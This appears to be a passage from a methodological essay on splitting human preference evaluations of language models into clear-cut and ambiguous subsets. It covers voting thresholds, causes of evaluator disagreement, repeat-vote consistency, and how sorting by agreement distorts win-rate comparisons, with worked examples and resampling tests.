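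Each evaluator added under the unanimity rule halves the number of hard items that pass as clear-cut, but also removes 5% of the remaining easy ones. In the example with 800 easy and 200 hard items, going from two evaluators to three removes about 50 hard items and 36 easy ones. The fourth evaluator removes 25 hard and 34 easy items, and the fifth removes about 12 hard and 33 easy ones, so from the fourth on, each evaluator removes more easy items than hard ones. That may be acceptable to someone who wants a clean test set and has items to spare, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to study the ambiguous subset, because with five evaluators about half of that subset would be easy items on which at least one evaluator made a mistake.

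A supermajority rule tolerates one or more slips. The table compares several rules on the same 1,000 items.

| Votes required | Easy items kept (of 800) | Hard items let in (of 200) | Noise in the clear-cut subset | Easy items as a share of the ambiguous subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 686 | 50 | 6.8% | 43% |
| 5 of 5 | 619 | 12.5 | 2.0% | 49% |
| 4 of 5 | 782 | 75 | 8.8% | 13% |
| 6 of 7 | 764 | 25 | 3.2% | 17% |
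| 8 of 9 | 743 | 8 | 1.0% | 23% |

Requiring four of five evaluators to agree, instead of all five, keeps 163 more easy items but admits six times as many hard ones as before, which is more than unanimity among three evaluators admits. Relaxing the rule works better when the panel is also enlarged. Six of seven keeps more easy items than three of three and admits half as many hard ones, and eight of nine keeps more easy items than five of five and admits fewer hard ones.

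Zhang and Su's remove-one-evaluator test becomes easier to pass by chance as the panel grows. If seven evaluators chose between the two options at random with equal probability on hard items, 45% of those items would have votes of 5–2 or wider and pass the test.

A researcher can also set the threshold by calculating the odds of chance agreement. In *Analyzing Disagreements*, Beigman Klebanov, Beigman and Diermeier (2008) had nine people mark the newspaper paragraphs that contained certain kinds of metaphor. The researchers calculated how often people would mark the same paragraph if each marked at random, at their own usual rate. Three or more marks would coincide by chance on 0.45% of paragraphs, and four or more on less than 0.03%. People marked even the most common kind of metaphor in only about 4% of paragraphs, so 0.45% was too much noise, and the researchers required four marks. Four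 marks out of nine were strong evidence, even without a majority, because marks were rare. When A and B are equally likely, as they often are in preference votes, the threshold has to be much higher.

### How well the assumptions hold

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge that their model is a simplification. They write that there may be more than one degree of hardness, and that a study with many evaluators would need a version that allows random errors on easy items. They defend coin-flipping as a first approximation because some people in the metaphor study rejected their own earlier marks when asked again weeks later. These people rejected 23% of their marks on paragraphs that only one or two people had marked, but only 4% of their marks on paragraphs with at least four marks.

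The following year, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2010) tested a more general version of the model in *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset*, using judgments from 441 crowdworkers on whether one sentence followed from another. Each of the 800 items received 20 votes, which the researchers divided at random into two sets of ten. A model with only two kinds of item, a true "yes" and a true "no", each with its own error rate, fitted one set badly, even when it allowed for differences between evaluators. Adding a third kind, on which people voted "yes" 55% of the time, gave a good fit to both sets. About 20% of the items belonged to this near-random group.

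That supports the idea of a separate group of hard items, but not the assumption that people never make mistakes on easy ones. The estimated error rate was about 10% on easy items where the answer was "yes" and 20% where it was "no". At those rates, requiring three evaluators to agree unanimously would move more than a quarter of the easy "yes" items and about half of the easy "no" items to the ambiguous subset. The evaluators were crowdworkers paid a cent for every two items, so careful experts would probably make fewer mistakes.

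Experts had already removed about 400 disputed items from this dataset before the crowdworkers saw it. Some of the remaining hard items may have stayed in because the experts happened to agree on them. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also suggest that some items may be hard for crowdworkers but not for experts. If so, whether an item is hard depends on the evaluator pool.

Many dissenting votes in the metaphor study also look like slips. When shown a well-supported mark that they had not made themselves, people accepted it 91% of the time. This rate may not carry over to preference tests, because a metaphor in a long text is easy to overlook, while a preference evaluator has to choose something on every item.

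Removing careless evaluators would help, but probably not enough. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimated that about a fifth of the evaluators in an older set of votes on the same 800 items voted without regard to the item. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts and found that typical evaluators, not just an unreliable few, were routinely inconsistent.

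The model also assumes independent coin flips, but a bias shared by evaluators makes their votes on an item dependent. Votes on different items can also be linked, because the same people vote on many of them. Pandita and colleagues simulated a comparison of two models using 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. When they resampled whole raters instead of treating each item's ratings as unrelated to the rest, the p-value for the difference in accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. Gamma may similarly overstate confidence if different groups of evaluators, some more careless than others, vote on different batches of items.

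The division into two types is the hardest assumption to defend. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight pairs. On another eight, more than 20% of its votes, and as many as 46%, went against its own majority. The remaining 13 pairs fell in between. These results look more like a range than two separate types, although one model voting repeatedly is not the same as a panel of people.

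*Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on training models to predict how preferences are distributed, gives each item its own pool share instead of using the two types. The pool share is the fraction of the whole evaluator pool that would prefer B, and the votes are a sample from that pool. With m independent votes, the variance of the estimated share is share × (1 − share) / m. For an evenly divided item, the standard error is 29 percentage points with three votes, 22 with five and 10 with 25.

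If 70% of the evaluator pool prefers response B, three evaluators will be unanimous 37% of the time, and 93% of those unanimous votes will be for B. Such a vote overstates how much the pool agrees, but it usually matches the pool's preference. A researcher who only needs to know which response most people prefer can therefore tolerate many such items. More votes per item are needed if the clear-cut subset should contain only items on which nearly the whole pool agrees, and the researcher must then specify how large a majority counts as clear-cut.

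## Why evaluators disagree, and whether the same items come out ambiguous again

Collecting more votes on an item shows how evenly evaluators divide, but not why. Two evaluators may disagree because they read an unclear query differently, because their tastes or values differ, or because one of them made a mistake. A clearer query would fix only the first problem. The reason for the disagreement also affects whether the same item would come out ambiguous in a new vote.

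### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read items from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which evaluators preferred different responses, and sorted the apparent causes into ten types in four classes. An item can have several causes, so the shares of items with each cause add up to about 160% in each dataset.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The query has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
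| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

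Evaluators can disagree when a task is underspecified. Given the query "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), one response described the server's strengths, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Evaluators can also disagree over style. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Refusals are another source of disagreement. When a query asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response objected that there were none, and the other listed some. Evaluators can also disagree when a response contains an error. When a query asked how to find a generator of a group of integers, one response proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead.

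The last class covers errors in the responses, which evaluators can overlook or weigh differently. It doesn't cover careless votes, which nobody can count by rereading the items because a wrong click doesn't affect the text.

Zhang and colleagues developed the list of causes on 100 items from each dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 new items from each. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the whole set of causes had to match. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. Agreement was therefore moderate, and small differences between the shares in the table mean little.

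A more serious problem is that the researchers assigned causes only to items that evaluators disagreed on. Many pairs of chatbot responses differ in length or layout, including pairs on which everyone agrees, so finding such a difference in a disputed item doesn't prove that it caused the dispute. Labelling some unanimous items in the same way would show whether these differences are more common when evaluators disagree.

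*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) studied evaluators as they voted, recording how they read two responses and which reason they gave for their choice, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". The link between stated reasons and agreement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). But evaluators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed more often, which suggests that some disagreement comes from indecision rather than opposing tastes.

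### What each kind of disagreement calls for

Researchers can supply the information missing from an underspecified query. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had three language models judge which of 3,580 queries from five datasets needed more context. All three models agreed that 1,881 did. The researchers then added follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", for instance, an evaluator might learn that the user has hypertension.

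Context raised average percentage agreement among three human evaluators by 3 to 9 points, depending on the models compared and on whether the models also saw the context. Only the largest gain was statistically significant. Agreement without context had been 66% to 71%, close to the roughly 69% that three people would average on this measure if they voted at random and chose a tie 10% of the time. Agreement was higher, at 77% to 83%, on items where one response met more of the added requirements than the other. Context therefore seems to help most when it gives evaluators a concrete difference to judge.

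A difference of taste can't be fixed this way. Adding "keep it short" to the necklace query would get evaluators to agree, but only by choosing one group's taste over the other's. Without that instruction, neither response is the correct one, so it is useful to estimate the share of people who prefer each.

Disagreements over values are also hard to resolve because a developer often has to adopt one policy for everyone, and votes can show how many people object to a refusal without establishing which policy is right. The number of items that divide evaluators this way depends on the queries. MultiPref includes queries from a dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals cause a much larger share of the disagreement in MultiPref than in HelpSteer2.

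Evaluators may also understand the instructions differently. As *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out, "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may vote consistently, so showing them the same items again would not reveal the problem. Researchers have to ask evaluators how they interpret the word, and then rewrite the instructions.

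Disagreement caused by mistakes is the only kind that more votes or a second look can remove. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their scores on a subset of the texts correlated only weakly. When two of them scored that subset again, their new scores correlated at 0.678, and they changed their scores most on the texts where they had been furthest apart. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, because the subset included texts with initial gaps of more than 50 points. Chance usually contributes to gaps that large, so they tend to shrink when texts are scored again.

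### Whether ambiguity belongs to the item

If ambiguity were a fixed property of an item, the same items should come out ambiguous when the question format changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with their 720 items, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The 33 annotators, all from a graduate computer science course, compared the responses in pairs and, at a different time, rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. Each item had the same two annotators in both formats. The researchers asked them to judge "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

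Overall agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for pairs. Ambiguous items, where evaluators differed by at least 3 points, were also about as common among single responses (9.8%) as among pairs (13%). But the ambiguous items were mostly different in the two formats. The size of the disagreement correlated at only 0.2 between formats, and the ambiguous sets had an overlap of 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical sets and unrelated sets of these sizes would score about 0.11.

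Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends more on the design of the experiment than on the item. Their results show that researchers can't use single ratings to find the pairs on which people will disagree. They are weaker evidence that ambiguity is not a stable property of items.

First, the formats measure different things. Suppose one annotator rates two responses 5 and 4, and another rates them 2 and 1. Their ratings are 3 points apart on each response, so both responses count as ambiguous, even though the annotators agree on which is better. People do differ widely in how they use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%.

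The second is that two votes per item leave a lot to chance. Take the earlier example of 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, in which evaluators pick the wrong response on 5% of easy items and choose at random on hard ones. If a new set of evaluators voted on the same items, many of those that were ambiguous the first time would come out clear-cut.

| Votes required for a clear-cut item | Ambiguous the first time | Ambiguous both times | Share that repeats |
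|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 176 | 57 | 33% |
| 3 of 3 | 264 | 129 | 49% |
| 4 of 5 | 143 | 79 | 55% |
| 8 of 9 | 249 | 189 | 76% |

With two votes, only a third of the ambiguous items repeat, even though the hard items are the same. An overlap of 0.25 is not far below that. The comparison is rough because Dsouza and Kovatchev used a 3-point gap and the same annotators both times. They would have needed to repeat one format unchanged to separate the effect of the format from ordinary noise.

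Their other results also suggest a good deal of noise. An annotator's choice between two responses matched the choice implied by their own single ratings 60% of the time, and matched another annotator's choice between the same responses 59% of the time. Combining the votes from both formats raised alpha on the ambiguous items from −0.69 to −0.11, which still means no agreement beyond chance.

Some sources of disagreement, such as an unclear category, persist from one round of rating to the next, unlike careless votes. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), raters sorted items into categories in several rounds, and agreement was lowest every time for the category "Fit & Aspect". This shows that the category was repeatedly hard to agree on, but not that the same individual items were.

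### Asking the same person twice

Repeat votes by the same person show how much disagreement can arise without any difference of opinion. When the ten people in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study voted again after three days, they preferred the same response in 68.0% of the 75 cases, counting strong and slight preferences together. The queries came from their own ChatGPT histories, so they should have known what they wanted from an answer. Some of the other 32% of votes may have changed to a tie rather than to the other response, and with only ten people, the true agreement rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

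A person who votes against their usual preference one time in five would match their own earlier vote 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If everyone in a pool usually preferred B on every item but was this inconsistent, three evaluators would be unanimous on only 52% of the items. A unanimity rule would then label nearly half of the test ambiguous, even though everyone had the same preferences.

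Inconsistent votes can have different causes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person's scores for the same response to the same query differed by at least 15 points. It attributed 25 cases to the lack of any real preference. One person, for example, scored an identical reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The paper attributed four of the other five cases to faulty measurement, such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

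They recommend excluding votes of the first kind or giving them less weight, and interpreting the second kind cautiously. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the counts don't show how common each kind is among all votes.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, propose using repeat votes to interpret disagreement. Their matrix crosses agreement between people with each person's consistency over time:

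| | People disagree with one another | People agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Each person is consistent** | Subjective: people hold different but stable views | Straightforward |
| **Each person is inconsistent** | Ambiguous, difficult or poorly judged | Systematic errors, or values that changed over time |

Evaluators can split evenly between A and B for different reasons. Half may always choose A while the other half always choose B, or everyone may choose at random. A single round of votes would look the same in both cases. If the same people voted again, they would all repeat their votes in the first case, but only half would on average in the second.

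The two measures have a simple relationship. If each person has a fixed probability of choosing B, and votes are independent, then

consistency of each person − agreement between people = 2 × variance of those probabilities across people

The gap therefore reflects lasting differences between people. It can be negative only by chance or when the assumptions fail, so few items should fall in the bottom right cell.

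Abercrombie and colleagues tried the matrix on 200 items from four language tasks, such as spotting offensive comments. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled every item twice, two weeks apart. On average, their second label differed from their first 25.8% of the time, and two different people gave different labels 33.3% of the time. If the formula's assumptions hold, about three quarters of the disagreement between people came from inconsistency and the rest from lasting differences.

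The researchers had selected all 200 items because the original annotators disagreed about them. Even so, 40% of the items fell in the straightforward cell and another 9% in the cell below it. The exact shares depend on the cutoff between high and low agreement, but another group of people largely agreed on many of the items.

The matrix was less useful for explaining why evaluators disagree. Two researchers read the items and labelled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They found this hard, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their final labels had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement (p = 0.26). Repeat votes can show whether a disagreement is stable, but nobody has shown that they can identify whether an item is a matter of opinion.

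### Clearer instructions or a different question

Researchers can also raise agreement by telling evaluators what to look for. *LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) compared three sets of instructions, using 15 experienced annotators and 20 queries. One group chose the response they preferred. Another first assessed each response against a five-point description of quality. The third first answered four to eight specific questions about each response, called unit tests. Experienced annotators had written these for each query to check that the responses were accurate and supported by the documents the model had retrieved.

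| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Unanimous queries | Highly divided queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 71% | 0.04 | 3 | 12 |
| Description of quality | 80% | 0.32 | 7 | 7 |
| Unit tests | 86% | 0.52 | 11 | 5 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 queries, but the change is large. Under a unanimity rule, the clear-cut subset would have grown from 3 queries to 11, even though the queries and responses stayed the same.

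The unit tests may have removed some confusion. Annotators who had been unsure what counted as a good response now had the same list of things to check and were less likely to overlook an unsupported claim. If they already wanted accuracy, the tests helped them apply their own standard.

But the tests also changed what annotators were judging. Annotators in the third group chose the response that passed more tests 89% of the time, so they were mostly judging accuracy and support from the documents. Annotators who preferred a shorter or friendlier response had less reason to vote for it. The higher kappa could mean that people still had these preferences but had stopped voting on them.

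To check whether the verdicts match people's preferences, a researcher could collect many free-choice votes on the same items and see whether most people prefer the response that passes more tests. The existing free-choice verdicts are not enough, because a kappa of 0.04 means those evaluators agreed barely more than expected by chance. Without the additional votes, a researcher can use the unit tests to measure accuracy, but should not claim that people agree on which response they prefer in the resulting clear-cut items.

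## Why two models can compare differently on the two subsets

Researchers usually report a win rate for each subset, and the two rates often differ. Sorting items by agreement produces such a gap even when all the items are alike, so the gap alone doesn't show that one model is much better on clear questions while the models are nearly equal on matters of taste.

### How sorting alone creates a gap

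If every item has the same number of votes, the overall win rate is the average of the two subset win rates, weighted by the number of items in each. In the invented case from the first section, three evaluators voted on each of 1,000 items and model B won 70% of the votes. A unanimity rule gives these results:

| Subset | Items | Votes for B | B's win rate by votes | B's win rate by majority labels |
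|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut | 370 | 1,029 of 1,110 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Ambiguous | 630 | 1,071 of 1,890 | 56.7% | 70.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 2,100 of 3,000 | 70.0% | 78.4% |

The weighted average of the subset win rates by votes is 0.37 × 92.7% + 0.63 × 56.7% = 70%.

The counts in the original table are what we would expect if every vote on every item had the same 0.7 probability of going to B, even though B seems to dominate the clear-cut items and lead only narrowly on the rest. All three evaluators would choose B with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, exactly one with probability 0.189, and none with probability 0.027. Over 1,000 items, that gives the table's counts of 343, 441, 189 and 27.

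The gap arises because the same votes determine both an item's subset and that subset's win rate. When B wins an item with one vote against it, the item goes to the ambiguous subset and takes the dissenting vote with it. If p is again the probability that an evaluator prefers B, and k evaluators vote on each item, B's expected win rates by votes are

clear-cut: p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k]

ambiguous: (p − p^k) / [1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k]

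Larger panels exaggerate the lead on clear-cut items. With five evaluators and p = 0.7, B would win 98.6% of the votes on clear-cut items and 64.1% on the others. With p = 0.55, B would win 65% of the votes on clear-cut items with three evaluators and 73% with five. With two evaluators, B always gets 50% of the votes on ambiguous items, because each of those items has one vote for each model.

Kappa can reveal that the items are alike. If each item has its own pool share for B, two votes on one item differ with probability 2 × share × (1 − share). Averaged over all items, this falls below the chance figure of 2p(1 − p) by twice the variance of the shares. For votes coded by model, it follows that

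kappa = variance of the pool shares / [p(1 − p)]

Kappa was 0 in the invented case because the items were identical, so their pool shares did not vary. If kappa were 0.428, as in Lv and colleagues' study, and B still won 70% of the votes, the pool shares would have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A kappa near zero suggests that sorting produced most of the gap. A higher kappa shows that items differ, but not how much of the gap comes from those differences.

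### Sorting with some votes and measuring with others

A researcher can remove this effect by leaving one vote out of the sorting and using only that vote to compute the win rate. With three votes per item, each vote can be left out in turn, and the item counts as clear-cut if the other two agree. In the invented case, B wins 1,218 of the 1,740 left-out votes on clear-cut items and 882 of the 1,260 on ambiguous ones, which is 70% in both subsets, so the gap disappears.

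Sorting can also hide a real difference. In another invented test, all evaluators agree on 400 easy items, and A is better on 60% of them. On the other 600 items, which are hard, each evaluator prefers B with probability 0.65. B's true win rate on the easy items is 40%, but with three evaluators B wins 55% of the unanimous items, because about 190 hard items are unanimous by chance and B wins most of them. The figure falls to 49% with five evaluators and 44% with seven. With three evaluators, B would therefore appear to lead on both subsets. If a fourth evaluator's votes were used only to measure the win rate, and not to sort the items, B would win 48% of the unanimous items. This is closer to the true 40%, but almost a third of those items would still be hard.

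### When the winner changes

If all items were alike, the same model should lead on both subsets, except that with two evaluators the models always tie at 50% on the ambiguous subset. If the winner changes, either the items differ or the change is due to chance in a small sample.

Elangovan and colleagues report such a change on MT-Bench between two models from 2023. They used items with at least three votes and compared majority labels, counting ties as a separate result. The counts below follow from their percentages. Claude-v1 had the most wins, with 14, so GPT-3.5 had at most 14.

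| Agreement on the item | Items | Claude-v1 wins | GPT-3.5 wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 14 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 60% to under 80% | 21 | 11 | At most 5 | At least 5 |
| Under 60% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 36 | 14 | At most 14 | At least 8 |

Claude-v1 leads overall and on the 21 contested items, but GPT-3.5 leads on the unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues note that evaluators hardly disagreed when the majority preferred GPT-3.5.

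Either lead could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 won 64% of the unanimous items (95% confidence interval 39% to 84%), and Claude-v1 won 52% of the contested ones (32% to 72%). Two equally good models would produce a result at least as lopsided as 9–2 about 6.5% of the time.

Comparing the subsets directly gives stronger evidence. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.018 for the difference in who wins, even if GPT-3.5 had all five possible wins on the contested items. But this is one of three model pairs in the main results, and the other two pairs had the same winner on both subsets. Correcting for three comparisons raises the p-value to about 0.055. Some items may also be two turns of the same conversation, in which case they would not be independent. The result is a good reason to collect more items, but it doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 was better on clear-cut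 questions.

Newer models also swap ranks between the subsets, though by smaller margins. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested models on whether an AI agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Three annotators agreed unanimously on 79 scenarios and split two to one on another 70. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the majority on 72.7% of the unanimous scenarios, against 68.6% for Qwen 3.6 27B. On the split scenarios, Qwen led by 47.4% to 41.7%. Of the ten models tested, one came first on both subsets and another came last on both.

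The gap between Sol and Qwen changes by about 10 percentage points from one subset to the other. If the difference between their scores on single scenarios has a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error of that change is about 8 points, so chance could easily explain it. In addition, these scores measure agreement with a majority label, whereas people in a preference test compare two responses directly.

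### When the better training set changes

In *Difficult Cases*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014) examined whether the same training data works best for both easy and hard items. They had 20 people judge whether words in a text were semantically "old", meaning related to an earlier word, or "new". A word was easy if at most two people or at least 17 called it old, and hard if a smaller majority of at least 60% agreed. They trained a simple classifier on different mixtures of easy and hard words and tested it on unseen words, repeating this with 25 random divisions of the data.

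| Training words | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Hard only | 62.0% | 62.6% |

The classifier did best on easy words when trained only on easy words, and best on hard words when its training data also included hard ones. The researchers traced this to rare word senses. A dictionary-based measure linked "deck" to "buy" through slang for bribery and drugs, although most people saw no connection. After training on such cases, the classifier relied less on this measure. The measure had been right about many of the easy old words, so the share of them that the classifier found fell from 53.3% to 42.2%.

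Each round tested about 250 easy words and 175 hard ones, so the differences amount to only roughly four easy words and two hard ones. Both differences were significant in a paired t-test, but the test treated the 25 rounds as independent even though they reused the same words.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found a similar trade-off with language models. Their dataset has 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects, each labelled sexist or not sexist by three native speakers of the dialect. They trained two models on either majority labels or vote shares, so that a 2–1 vote for "sexist" became a target of two thirds. They measured how far the models' predictions were from the annotators' votes.

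Training on vote shares brought predictions closer to the votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, and moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. The confidence intervals excluded zero in all of these cases. This happened probably because the models became less certain about everything. A prediction of 80% is closer than one of 100% to a two-thirds vote, but further from a unanimous one. The models did not learn to reliably identify which comments people disagreed on. The difference also depends on the scoring method, since accuracy on the majority labels barely changed.

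### What can differ between the items

A real difference between the subsets can come from the models' policies on when to act, ask or refuse. In Pochampally's study, Sol acted in 54.8% of the scenarios where the majority would have held back, compared with 20.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But Flash-Lite held back in 29.0% of the scenarios where the majority would have acted, compared with 19.4% for Sol. How the two models compare on a subset therefore depends on how many scenarios of each kind it contains.

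Some of these scenarios also divide people. Pochampally wrote 12 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the user had asked for the action. Without the request, the share of annotators' votes for acting fell from 81% to 53%, while every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 points. On such items, a more permissive model could win about half the votes even if it lost badly wherever acting was plainly wrong.

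Style can have a similar effect. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with and without about 2,800 expert-curated answers based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. The model trained with them averaged 340 words per response, against 152 for the baseline, and the longer its response was relative to the baseline's, the more likely it was to win (correlation 0.355). Some of this may reflect better content, since evaluators were instructed to reward completeness. In general, evaluators are likely to agree in rejecting a response with a serious error, whatever its length. When both responses are sound, length and tone matter more, so a model whose main advantage is style may gain most of its lead on ambiguous items. But if nearly all the evaluators share the same taste, style can produce clear-cut verdicts.

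The subsets may also cover different topics. Lv and colleagues' experts agreed more about law than about the arts, so a unanimity rule would put more law questions in the clear-cut subset. Suppose B wins 80% of the votes on law and 40% on the arts in both subsets. If law makes up 70% of the clear-cut subset and 40% of the ambiguous one, B's win rates are 68% and 56%. If the two topics are weighted equally, B's win rate is 60% in both subsets. Differences between topics can be large. Sencar and colleagues had three teams of experts each write 50 test prompts, and the teams emphasized different topics. The model trained on the curated answers beat the baseline by 80.0% to 6.7% on one team's prompts, but by only 33.3% to 20.7% on another's.

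When a study pools several opponents, the mix of opponents can differ between the two subsets. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* found that evaluators agree less when two systems are close in quality, so a model's ambiguous subset will contain more comparisons with opponents of similar quality. Clear-cut win rates for different pairs of models may also rest on different queries, because a query can be clear-cut for one pair and ambiguous for another. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which compares mathematical proofs written by language models, two annotators agreed on all five aspects of quality for one pair of models' solutions to a problem but disagreed about another pair's solutions to the same problem.

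### Testing the difference

Researchers who report different results for the two subsets should give a confidence interval for the difference itself. Two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. The interval can be found by resampling:

1. Compute B's win rate in each subset and subtract one from the other.
2. Draw queries at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many as the original test. Keep all the items and votes that belong to each query.
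3. Compute the difference again, and repeat the process a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing whole queries keeps the interval from being too narrow, as it would be if votes on the same query, which tend to be similar, were treated as unrelated. Bazaid and Zubiaga resampled whole comments 2,000 times and used the same samples for both models in each comparison. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) resampled in clusters to compare two ways of collecting a model's judgments. The difference in kappa was 0.107, with an interval of 0.053 to 0.163.

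An interval that excludes zero doesn't show that the items differ, because sorting alone can produce a gap. To check for this, the researcher can repeat the test with votes that weren't used to sort the items. The researcher can also shuffle each evaluator's votes across the items, sort the items again and recompute the gap, repeating this many times. In the 1,000-item case, shuffling would produce gaps of around 36 points, the same as the observed gap. To establish that the winner changes, the researcher must also show that B's win rate is reliably above 50% in one subset and reliably below it in the other.

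These tests need many items. Lee estimates that a 90% chance of detecting a preference margin of δ at the 5% significance level requires about 2.63/δ² votes, excluding ties. A margin of 10 points (a 60% win rate) requires about 263 votes. A difference between two subsets is harder to detect because both win rates are uncertain. If the subsets are equal in size, each needs about 5.26/D² items, where D is the difference in win rates by majority labels.

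| Difference between the subsets | Items needed in each subset, without ties |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 2,100 |
| 10 points | 530 |
| 20 points | 130 |
| 30 points | 60 |

The table counts items rather than votes because three unanimous votes on an item add only one majority label. By the same approximation, the MT-Bench case could reliably reveal only a difference of 64 points or more, because it has just 11 unanimous items and at most 16 contested ones after ties are removed. If one model led 60–40 on one subset and the other model led 60–40 on the other, a study would need about 263 items in each subset to have about an 81% chance of confirming both leads.

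Lee warns that an inconclusive comparison often means there were too few votes, not that the models are equally good. This is a bigger risk in a subset, which contains only part of the data. Majority labels can make the comparison even less stable. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a paper on combining annotators' votes, found in simulations that hard items increased every method's error and that rankings based on majority labels were especially sensitive. The ambiguous subset's win rate is therefore worth reporting from individual votes as well as from majority labels.

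### Low agreement with a steady overall preference

Evaluators can disagree about many items and still prefer the same model overall. Sencar and colleagues asked three senior scholars to compare responses to 150 prompts by choosing either response, a tie or "both fail". Agreement across all comparisons was low (Fleiss' kappa = 0.142), yet each scholar preferred the model trained on the curated answers to the baseline overall.

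| Evaluator | Curated model wins | Baseline wins | Tie | Both fail | Curated model's share without ties and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar 1 | 35.3% | 7.3% | 25.3% | 32.0% | 83% |
| Scholar 2 | 58.0% | 14.0% | 22.0% | 6.0% | 81% |
| Scholar 3 | 60.7% | 22.0% | 12.0% | 5.3% | 73% |

Part of the disagreement was about when to call both responses failures, which doesn't directly affect which model leads. The rest resembles the 1,000-item case, where kappa was 0 although B won 70% of the votes. If most evaluators favor the same model on most items, that model can have a clear lead even when we can't tell from the votes which items are exceptions.

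Sencar and colleagues avoided treating the three votes on a prompt as independent by taking the majority verdict for each prompt. They then tested the verdicts that favoured one model and found that the curated model's lead was significant (p < 0.001). The scholars had helped to develop the standard and had led the teams that wrote the answers, so their agreement on the overall winner may not extend to other evaluators.

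Sencar and colleagues also compared the curated model with a version trained on additional preference data. These models were closer, and the overall preference was less consistent. Kappa fell to 0.036, and the newer version led by 28.0% to 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). One scholar clearly preferred the newer version, while another was almost evenly divided.

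Rankings of several models can also stay the same despite considerable disagreement. On the MultiPref items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, Jha found that the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time but ranked the six models identically. However, two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, and at least one model changed rank in 28% of Jha's resamples. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching from experts to crowdworkers would change the ranking.

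## Why automatic judges and reward models score differently on the two subsets

Researchers test an LLM judge or reward model by measuring how often it agrees with human votes. Agreement is usually higher on clear-cut items than on ambiguous ones, and much of that difference would appear even if the judge or model never made a mistake.

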